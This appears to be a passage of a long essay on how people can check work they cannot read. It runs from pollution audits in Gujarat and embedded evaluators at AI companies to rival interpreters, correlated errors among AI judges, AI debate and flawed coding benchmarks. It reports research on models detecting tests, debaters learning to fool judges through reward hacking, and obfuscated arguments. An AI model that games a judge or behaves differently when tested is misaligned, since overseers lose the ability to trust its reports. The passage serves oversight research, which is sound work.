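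Gujarat already certified its auditors. Each team needed four members with suitable scientific or engineering degrees, and the regulator recertified it every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But the plants chose and paid their own auditors, and everyone involved told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

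Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (around $480 at the time) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. So at least some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system for two years. These plants had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random, and the auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

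Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants still under the old system. For particles in the air, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were over it. Of the auditors' figures, 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Honest mistakes would have fallen on both sides of the limit, so these auditors were apparently choosing figures that would pass without looking too good.

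Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported about 84% of readings as within the limits, while 56% of the repeat readings were. Under the new system, this gap fell from 29 percentage points to roughly 5. Some false reporting continued, since readings just below the limit for particles were still more than twice as common in the audits as in the repeat readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new one. Even if better auditors volunteered for the new system, that cannot explain the whole improvement. These firms already had the certificates and the skills to report accurately, but under the old system they had little reason to do so.

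Plants under the new system also polluted less. Their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in a separate survey about six months after the last audits, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The share of readings within the limits barely changed, since the improvement came from the worst polluters. The regulator often cut off a plant's electricity or threatened to close it for exceeding a limit tenfold, but rarely did so for a small excess, so plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to get them punished.

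The experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reporting improved in the first year, before accuracy affected anyone's pay. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped again when the bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, although the researchers had not assigned them at random. The repeat visits probably helped too. Audit firms whose work had recently been checked at a plant under the old system became more accurate at such plants, presumably because they expected more checks.

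Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the new system depended on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the repeat visits. Without the visits, an assigned auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent readings or take a bribe. They also warn that the checkers might start colluding with auditors after a few years. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mostly from lower pollution.

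Gujarat's regulator approved a version of the reform in 2012 and put it into practice in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the experiment. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* adds that software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant.

A 20% check was enough to change the auditors' behaviour because they could not tell which readings the colleges would repeat and they had something to lose. If an auditor invented ten readings, there was an 89% chance that the colleges would repeat at least one of them. For an AI system, random checks during training can work much like the bonuses, by making accurate reports score better. Once the system is in use, a check that leads to no further training gives it no comparable reason to be accurate.

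Under both the old and new systems, plants knew the date of an audit in advance and could run their pollution controls properly just for that day, so even an honest auditor might have understated their usual pollution. Outside testers of an AI model face the same problem if the model detects that it is being tested.

### Assessors inside AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same. These evaluators could examine how a company trains and uses its models, as well as the finished product.

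METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already tried part of this from outside. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The report covered the risks over a month from AI agents working inside the companies, rather than the risks from one model at its release.

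On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive the promised access. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information from their reports but cannot veto publication. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited publication rights.

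A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced narrower agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

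Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. That seems right, since an employee isn't limited to an agreed list of questions. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill a different commitment, a White House accord on outside evaluation, and Mowshowitz accepts that they may well.

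#### Who chooses and who pays?

Both companies chose their own assessors, which is an obvious weakness judging by the Gujarat experiment. Under Gujarat's reformed system, a plant could not dismiss an auditor who wrote an unfavorable report, whereas an AI company can decline to renew its agreement with an assessor.

Payment is less of a problem in METR's case. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no money from Anthropic for its first assessment there, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. OpenAI's protocols include rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. Neither company's assessors have anything like Gujarat's central fund, which paid auditors a fixed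 fee that the plants could not influence.

Evaluators can also have non-financial conflicts of interest. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argued that METR is too small, that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, and that METR's staff are too close to the people they assess. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges points out that accounting rules would generally disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

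METR's later work is some evidence against the charge of leniency. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR had also read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and in which Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. One of the main indicators implied 1.97. METR said publicly that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Nobody outside the company could have made that correction without seeing the private version.

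#### Who chooses what to examine?

The sampling arithmetic works only if the company doesn't choose the sample. Assessors with employee-like access could draw 300 records of a model's work at random themselves. If the company chooses the records, finding no errors in them doesn't establish any limit on the error rate in the rest.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to confirm or refute. Such claims would suit random sampling. If a company claimed that its monitoring covered every internal use of a model, for example, an assessor could draw 300 sessions at random and check each for a monitoring record. One missing record would refute the claim, and finding all 300 would support coverage above 99%. But the model might still have done something harmful that the monitoring failed to recognise.

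The agreed scopes at OpenAI give the company a say in which questions the assessors pursue. A narrow scope can be useful, as six weeks on one set of tests may reveal more than six weeks of unfocused looking around the company. But because the scope is narrow, a favourable report from Transluce would be no evidence about OpenAI's security or about models the tests did not cover.

There are also few assessors for the amount of work. METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks and included around 15 interviews. That may have been enough for its purpose, which was to estimate how fast the company's research was moving, but the same effort would have covered little of the company's code.

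#### Who may remove the evidence?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. But the report discloses that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The terms of the assessment allowed Anthropic to remove any information that was not already public. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

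METR did have the right to say that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Apollo negotiated a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, which can remove confidential information and ask to delay publication. These rights at least let readers tell how much they are taking on trust. METR's spring report, by contrast, identified any important evidence that was missing.

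In November, a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the missing evidence. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to provide it in the reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Verification would be useful even if METR were entirely honest, because much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another competent evaluator might have read it differently. Gujarat had engineering colleges repeat the auditors' measurements, but no second evaluator has published its own reading of the evidence METR saw. OpenAI has four assessors, but their role is not to repeat each other's work. A company that cannot publish its evidence could still show it to a second evaluator under the same confidentiality terms and let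 that evaluator publish whether it reached the same conclusion.

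## Can a second expert, or two rival ones, replace reading?

When a witness in an American lawsuit testifies in Mandarin, the lawyers on the witness's side often bring a second interpreter to check the official one. According to a 2013 guide from the Association of Corporate Counsel, this check interpreter listens and offers corrections during depositions, where lawyers question a witness before the trial. Check interpreters have often helped to prepare the witness, so they may know the technical terms better than the official interpreter.

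The guide cites a study in which Spanish interpreters got a third of leading questions wrong in court and 45% wrong in depositions, usually by making them less leading. For example, "You reported this, didn't you?" would become "Did you report this?" The change hurts the lawyer asking the question, who may not speak Spanish, and a check interpreter working for the witness's side has no reason to mention it.

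A checker that shares one side's interests therefore looks for errors that harm that side, so each side needs its own. This is a long-standing convention in formal diplomacy, according to Unprofessional Translation (2012), a blog about interpreting. A single word can matter in such talks. WHYY's *The pressures of being an interpreter at a high-stakes summit* reports that arms talks between George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1990 stopped abruptly because a Soviet interpreter said "verifying" instead of "verified", which can confuse the inspecting country with the one being inspected.

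In *Dear Negotiation Coach*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, Sanda Kaufman, a professor who has also interpreted in negotiations, describes being the only interpreter at a meeting between an American businessman and foreign officials who owed him money for pig vaccines. The officials discussed how to avoid paying in front of Kaufman, perhaps assuming that an interpreter from their own country would not give them away. Kaufman translated everything, and the businessman broke off the talks and got help from American officials. Another interpreter could have left those remarks out without the businessman knowing.

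Steve Witkoff, the US envoy in talks on the war in Ukraine, took that risk at three meetings with Vladimir Putin in early 2025. He broke with protocol by relying on the Kremlin's interpreters, according to the American Translators Association's *Trump Envoy Relied on Kremlin Interpreter in Meetings with Putin*. Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, called this "a very bad idea" in the Kyiv Independent's *Witkoff uses Kremlin translators in meetings with Putin, NBC reports*. An American interpreter, even a silent one, might have made the Kremlin's interpreters more careful, because they would have known that someone could report an omission.

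Rival interpreters can become less adversarial when they get on well. *When Your "Check Interpreter" Becomes Your "Team Interpreter"*, an article from NAJIT, an American association of court interpreters, recommends that the two help each other with difficult terms. This should reduce honest mistakes, but a check interpreter who sees the official one as a teammate may be slower to accuse them of misleading listeners.

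### What to do when they disagree

A lawyer who knows no Mandarin still needs a way to handle disagreements between Mandarin interpreters. In one case in the Association of Corporate Counsel's guide, an official interpreter and one from each side conferred over every dispute until they agreed, which the judge found "enormously costly". Some courts leave the choice to the jury, whose members may not know the language either. In *Malpico v. Newman Machine Co.*, the interpreters disagreed so often that the court let only the official one speak on the record, which removed the check that a second interpreter provides. Karton, in *Reducing the Impact of Mistranslated Testimony in International Arbitral Hearings*, complains that most rules and guides for international arbitration recommend avoiding translation and do little to improve it.

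A disagreement is still useful, because it gives the lawyer a question about one word instead of a day of testimony that the lawyer cannot check. In a Mandarin deposition where the parties argued over the word "affiliated", the lawyer could have asked the witness again in plainer terms, or paid another interpreter for ten minutes. But translation cannot settle some disputes. Love and Gupta, two lawyers who write about arbitration, describe an investor's claim against Kosovo that failed in 2022. The English version of a law contained a guarantee that the Albanian and Serbian versions did not. Even with a perfect translation of each, the tribunal would still have had to decide which version counted.

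A checker's silence is harder to interpret. Courts often treat it as acceptance. One Spanish-speaking plaintiff brought her daughter to check the interpreting at a deposition, but nobody on her side objected until the official interpreter had left, and the court kept the faulty version. The rule gives checkers a reason to object promptly, but it doesn't make the translation correct. The daughter may have missed the interpreter's errors.

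### When both checkers miss the same error

Suppose two bilingual nurses check Chinese discharge sheets, and each misses 20% of the serious errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss 4% of the errors. But they may have trained at the same school and learned the same wrong term. If each misses a share *m*, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

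With a correlation of 0.5, both nurses miss an error 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%, of the time. The second nurse therefore cuts missed errors from 20% to 12%, not to the 4% expected if their misses were independent. When one nurse misses an error, the other misses it too 60% of the time.

Language models share much of their training text, so their errors may well overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On one leaderboard of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies.

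In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate. Choosing a judge from a different company does not remove this bias if the two models still make similar mistakes.

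More judges add surprisingly little. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges,

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*],

which for nine judges gives 2.2. However many similar judges one added, the figure could not exceed 1/*r*, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

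Some of those errors may be defensible readings, because the "right" answer was the one most of 100 people chose, and people disagree on many of the items. But Kohli found about the same number of effective judges on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models on that kind of task. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have that correlation, both will be wrong on nearly 5% of items, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. The second judge would catch only about 40% of the first one's errors.

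Much weaker open models made different mistakes from the leading models, with an error correlation of only 0.07. Adding five of them to a panel of six leading models raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three best models did better on their own, at 93.3%. Rather than give the weaker models a vote, a principal might get more from them by sending a person the items on which they disagree with the leading models.

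These measurements come from tests in English, and AI judges seem to be less reliable in languages with less training text. In 2024 Hada and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings with 20,000 human judgments in eight languages and found the model's ratings too high. They recommended checking them against native speakers' judgments, especially in languages with little training text or a non-Latin script. A year later, Fu and Liu gave several models the same items in 25 languages. The models' verdicts often changed with the language (average kappa about 0.3) and were least consistent in languages with little training text.

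Newer models have probably improved, but a hospital that uses one model to translate into Armenian and another to judge the translation still has reason to worry, because both models learned from much the same small stock of Armenian text and may share more misunderstandings than they do in English. As with back-translation, an Armenian speaker would have to check a sample to measure how many of the translation errors the judge catches.

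### Critics that give reasons

An AI critic, unlike an AI judge, tells a person what is wrong, so the person does not have to accept its verdict on trust. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to write criticisms of code. On naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its criticisms to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also invented bugs, but people working with it invented fewer than it did alone and caught a similar number of real ones.

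*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps a weaker AI judge. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles and argued for its answer. In one condition, a second copy of the model also said whether it agreed with the answer and why. In both conditions, the judge saw the problem and the answer and had to decide whether the answer was right.

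With three of the five pairs of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that weights right and wrong answers equally, mostly by helping the judge reject wrong answers. The critic made no difference with the other two pairs, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to report the critic's disagreement instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish that a critic must be better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and that the judge must check its objections, but both conditions are sensible, and a company could test for them in advance. Further rounds of argument after the first criticism added almost nothing.

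If a critic reports that the billing software double-charges some customers, such as those who move house in February, the manager can enter such a customer and see the double charge. But when a critic of the Chinese discharge sheet says that a phrase means "keep taking", the doctor has no way to test the claim.

### Two models before a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. Two models argue for opposing answers, a person or weaker model decides which is right, and training rewards the winner. The researchers hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than exposing one. Like rival interpreters, each debater gains by pointing out the other's errors.

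Many of the experiments have used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages that the first sandwiching study also used. In 2023 Michael and colleagues had people debate the answers before judges who could not see the passage. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which one expert argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that many errors in the consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A patient with only one interpreter runs the same risk of having important information obscured.

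In 2024, Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after reading a debate. AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. The debaters could quote the hidden passage, and software confirmed for the judge that each quotation was exact.

Later that year, a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton tested debate on mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, where the judge could see everything the debaters could. Debate still did better than consultancy, but not consistently better than the AI judge answering alone. The comparison with consultancy gave debate an advantage, because the researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues avoided this by letting the model defend its own answer.

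People may gain more from debate than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, but people who questioned a single consultant instead did not improve.

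That is a real correction, but the judges were choosing between two statements, so guessing would have scored 50%. Weighted voting among several human judges worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. When similar judges discussed a case, those in the minority gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

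Rival advisers may not always be best for a weak judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their differences step by step. This did 6.3% better than debate with the weakest judges, but about 3% worse with stronger ones. The result comes from one pair of advisers, and a second pair showed no clear effect of the judge's ability. Cooperation also depends on at least one adviser being willing to contradict the other, which a principal who suspects deception cannot assume.

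A debater can win without giving the judge a fair picture. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a judge can reach the right verdict from accurate statements and still be misled by how the debaters framed them. For instance, a doctor might correctly conclude that a translated warning is accurate but come away from the debate thinking the risk is trivial.

### Training the debaters

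In most of these experiments, the debaters did not learn from the judge's decisions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opponent can stop a model from learning to fool the judge. They trained a Gemini model to solve hard mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They did not use the correct answers as a reward, but used them to see when the judge was being fooled.

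When the model earned its reward only by convincing the judge, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions, and the critic gained whatever the solver lost. The judge's ability to recognise correct answers held roughly steady, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with debate, at 74.7% against 72.6% without it. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

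Keeping accuracy near its peak matters more than the two extra points, because a developer with no answer key cannot tell when accuracy starts to fall and so cannot know when to stop training. A weaker judge was fooled sooner, but adding a round in which the solver replied to the critic made up for this.

The critic can learn to fool the judge too. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. They stopped this by limiting the critic to 150 words, though that also leaves less room to explain a subtle mistake. They think debate training will probably produce a critic that fools the judge unless developers restrict the players. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

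The team also instructed the model to behave badly, and training still raised its accuracy. That is encouraging, but bad behavior that was instructed may be much easier to train away than a tendency to deceive that the model developed on its own.

### Quotations that the judge cannot read

The judges in the QuALITY experiments could read the quotations. Elasky and colleagues note that debate helped less when judges could also see the passage, which suggests that debate helped partly by finding the right sentence. If the passage were in Chinese and the judge read only English, an exact quotation would prove that the words were there, but not what they meant. One debater could say that a phrase meant "stop for now" and the other that it meant "keep taking". None of the experiments above tested this case.

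The debating models would have to present evidence the doctor could read, such as a dictionary entry or a medicine label printed in both languages. They could also agree on which phrase was in dispute, so that a bilingual colleague could check it by telephone in a minute instead of reading the whole sheet. The doctor would then need much less of a trusted reader's time, but would still need that reader. And if both models misunderstood a phrase in the same way, neither would dispute it.

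Theoretical work on debate similarly assumes that the judge can understand what they inspect. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that a judge can reach the right decision after inspecting a very small part of a transcript. This could help an engineer with 30,000 changes to review, but not a doctor who cannot understand even that small part.

### Disagreements over a shade of meaning

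Suppose two models agree that a Chinese sentence tells a patient to eat less salt, but disagree about whether it is an order or a mild suggestion. Neither can point to a single fact that settles the question, because the evidence is spread across thousands of other sentences that use the same phrase. Each of those sentences is weak evidence, and to interpret it the models may have to settle what its other words mean. A model may also understand the phrase well without being able to identify the texts it learned it from. Alignment researchers have made the same objection using an imaginary alien language that no human speaks.

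Debate was meant to break a large disagreement into smaller ones until a person could judge one directly. Even where that is possible, a dishonest debater can make an argument with so many steps that an honest opponent cannot find the faulty step. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of rules that prevents it for some kinds of argument.

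In their example, a debater called Alice defends a claim that counts as true if most published papers on the subject support it. She says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half support it, so she has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of her list of supporting papers. If her opponent, Bob, picks a paper from that list at random, he has at least a 25% chance of finding a false statement. They then debate that paper in the same way, and continue until they reach a question simple enough for a person to judge.

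If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support her, one error among those 50 could overturn the result, and Bob might have to check them all to find it. Under Li and colleagues' rules, Bob can show that her argument is this fragile, in which case she loses.

If Bob's chance of picking a false statement is at least 1/*s* at each step, his chance of still being on the trail of one after *d* steps is at least

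(1/*s*)*ᵈ*.

With *s* = 4 and five steps, this is 1 in 1,024, so a few thousand repetitions would very probably expose Alice. Checking everything could mean examining 99⁵ statements, or about 9.5 billion. Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules could do fundamentally better without assuming more about how people make their judgments.

This partly answers the objection about shades of meaning, since a conclusion drawn from many weak pieces of evidence can be quite stable. If a model's argument is that two-thirds of the uses of the phrase are orders, its opponent can pick a few at random for a Chinese speaker to read. If only 50 of 99 uses can be shown to be orders, the argument fails under the rules. That seems reasonable, because patients would probably disagree about the phrase too. But the method needs a list of uses and someone who can judge each one, which a model's general sense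 of a phrase doesn't provide.

When two models disagree about a phrase in a discharge sheet, the doctor often doesn't need to settle the argument. The doctor can have the translator replace the phrase with a daily limit in grams, which both models are likely to read the same way. Similarly, a lawyer can sometimes ask a witness the question again in simpler words. Neither remedy works for a letter from someone who has died or a contract already signed, because the court has to interpret the exact wording.

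## Can the principal judge by results instead?

The manager of the billing software can find out that it overcharges people without understanding its code, because customers will read their invoices and some will complain. A principal can judge work by its results instead of reading it if the results come soon, if the principal can see them and trace them to the work, and if someone can undo the damage from bad work.

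A program that prints invoices comes close to meeting all of these conditions. For a month, the manager can run the old and new versions on the same customers, send out only the old version's invoices, and look at every total that differs. Any difference must come from the change, and a refund will correct most of the mistakes that slip through. But a trial in June will not reveal that the new version double-charges customers who move house in February.

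A security library, which other programs use to encrypt data or check passwords, is much harder to judge by its results. It works just as well for ordinary users whether or not it has a security flaw. The first visible result may be a theft years later, and the company may never learn which of its programs the thief exploited. Replacing the library would not recover the stolen records.

A mistranslated consent form may go unnoticed whatever the result of the operation. Suppose the Chinese version omits the risk of deafness from an ear operation. If the operation goes well, the hospital will record a success, although the patient never agreed to the risk. If the patient goes deaf, the surgeon will see a known complication and have no reason to suspect the translation.

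### What happens to the patients

Hospitals record many results, and researchers have compared them for patients with and without professional interpreters. Kwan and colleagues reviewed 37 such studies, 30 of them from the United States. The clearest result for readmissions comes from Lindholm and colleagues, who found that 24.3% of patients without an interpreter at admission and discharge were readmitted within 30 days, compared with 14.9% of those who had one both times. In another study, readmissions fell while a hospital ran a programme to improve access to interpreters, but the improvement did not last. Three more studies found no link.

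Length of stay is even harder to interpret. In one American study, patients whose doctors used professional interpreters stayed longest, but they also had the most other illnesses, so the doctors had probably called interpreters for the sickest patients. An Australian study found shorter stays when patients had an interpreter only in the emergency department, and longer stays when they had one only on the ward. It isn't obvious whether a hospital should want shorter or longer stays, since a patient who can finally explain a second problem may stay longer to have it treated.

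Patients' understanding of what they were told is a more direct result, and a hospital can measure it the same day. After one American hospital put interpreter telephones at patients' bedsides, the share who gave adequate informed consent to a procedure rose from 29% to 54%, which still left almost half without it. A similar study of patients going home found no significant change in how prepared they were overall, although the share who knew what their medicines were for rose from 88% to 97%.

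Some of the studies asked people only whether they had understood. In one, 97% of mothers with a telephone interpreter said they understood everything the doctor explained, compared with 80% of those with an ad hoc interpreter. But a mother who receives a clear but wrong instruction will also say she understood it. Asking parents to name their child's diagnosis is better, because staff can compare the answer with the child's record.

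All these studies compare groups, and we can learn little from them about any one conversation. Suppose that one conversation in ten is badly interpreted, and that bad interpreting raises the chance of readmission from 14.9% to 24.3%, as lacking an interpreter seemed to do in the study by Lindholm and colleagues. If a patient is readmitted, the chance that their interpreting was bad rises only from 10% to about 15%, and about three-quarters of the patients with bad interpreting will not be readmitted.

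A hospital could instead compare its interpreters by readmissions alone, but it would need about 280 patients for each to tell a bad one from a good one at the usual statistical standards. An interpreter of a rare language may not see that many in several years, and the comparison would still be misleading if one interpreter got the sicker patients. A bilingual colleague would identify a bad interpreter sooner by listening to a few conversations.

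### Making the seller answer for the result

If principals cannot judge the work, perhaps they can make the agent responsible for how it turns out. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested this in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), using a laboratory market with 936 participants. Each buyer had either a minor or a serious problem but did not know which. A cheap treatment solved only minor problems, while an expensive one solved both. The buyer saw a price for each treatment and decided whether to deal with the seller. If they did, the seller learned what the problem was, chose a treatment and charged one of the two prices.

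Dulleck and colleagues varied two rules separately. Under liability, the seller had to provide a treatment that solved the problem. Under verifiability, the seller could deliberately provide the wrong treatment but had to charge for the one provided. The table shows the results when buyers could neither recognise sellers nor choose between them.

| Rules in force | Offers accepted | Share of possible gains achieved | Serious problems given the cheap treatment |
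|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | not allowed |
| Both | 82% | 81% | not allowed |

Standard economic theory predicts that either rule is enough. With verifiability, sellers could win buyers' trust by setting prices that earned them the same profit on both treatments, which would remove the temptation to provide the wrong one. Only about 4% of offers had such prices. The most common prices were 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, which cost the seller four units more to provide, so the seller earned two units more by providing the cheap one.

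Buyers could tell whether their problem had been solved, and they were less likely to accept the next offer after a bad treatment. But they learned slowly, and without liability they earned less on average than if they had refused every offer. Letting them recognise sellers they had dealt with before helped little. When neither rule applied, recognising sellers raised the share of accepted offers to 63%, but sellers still gave the cheap treatment for 56% of serious problems. This may be partly because a buyer with a minor problem is satisfied with a seller who always provides the cheap treatment. A careless translator who mostly gets easy discharge sheets can build a good reputation in the same way.

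Competition also did not help when neither rule applied. Prices fell and buyers accepted more offers, but sellers gave the cheap treatment for 73% of serious problems. But even with no rules and no competition, 27% of sellers provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

These results are a reason not to rely on records of what an agent did. An itemised bill can prove that a translator spent two hours on a consent form, but not that the form needed only two hours. The case for liability is weaker than the table suggests, because the rule in the experiment was much stricter than any law. It prevented sellers from providing a bad treatment, rather than making them pay damages for one. A real patient would have to discover the mistranslation and then prove that it caused the harm, so a translator has little to fear from errors that are rarely discovered.

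For AI systems, the closest equivalent to the experiment's rule is a control that stops bad work from taking effect. The manager could have the payment system block any second charge to an account for the same month, even if the new code requests one. This works for failures that someone can describe in advance, but nobody can write a similar rule that blocks every wrong Chinese sentence.

### Tests as early results

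Automated tests, like the pharmacist's 20 worked doses, let a principal see some of a program's results before anyone relies on it. They cover only the cases somebody thought to include, unlike a mathematical proof that the code is correct.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, shows how hard it is to write good tests. Each problem is a real fault in one of 12 open-source projects. The model reads a description of the fault and changes the code without seeing the tests. The changed code must then pass every test in two sets, one that failed before the fault was fixed and one that should pass both before and after.

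OpenAI helped create this set in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model could not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. These were the problems most likely to be flawed, so that figure does not apply to the whole set, but it means that at least 16% of the 500 problems were defective.

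Most of the flawed tests rejected correct work. In one case, the tests required a function name, "get_annotation", that the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another, the description covered one fault while the tests covered three.

The other reason was that models had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all recall details of particular problems or their solutions. Gemini reproduced one fix when given only the problem's identification number. A model that remembers the fix will pass the tests, but its score does not show how well it would handle a company's private billing code.

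OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the set's 731 public tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the problem the engineers named most often was that the tests were too thin to catch an incomplete fix.

Thin tests are the more dangerous kind for a principal who cannot read code, because nobody asks questions when a test passes half a fix. A test that wrongly rejects good work loses the manager time, but the manager will probably ask someone why it failed. OpenAI needed five engineers per task to find these flaws in tests that the projects' own developers had written. A manager who lets the AI system write its own tests has even less protection, because a system that gets the billing rules wrong in its code will probably make the same mistake in its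 tests.

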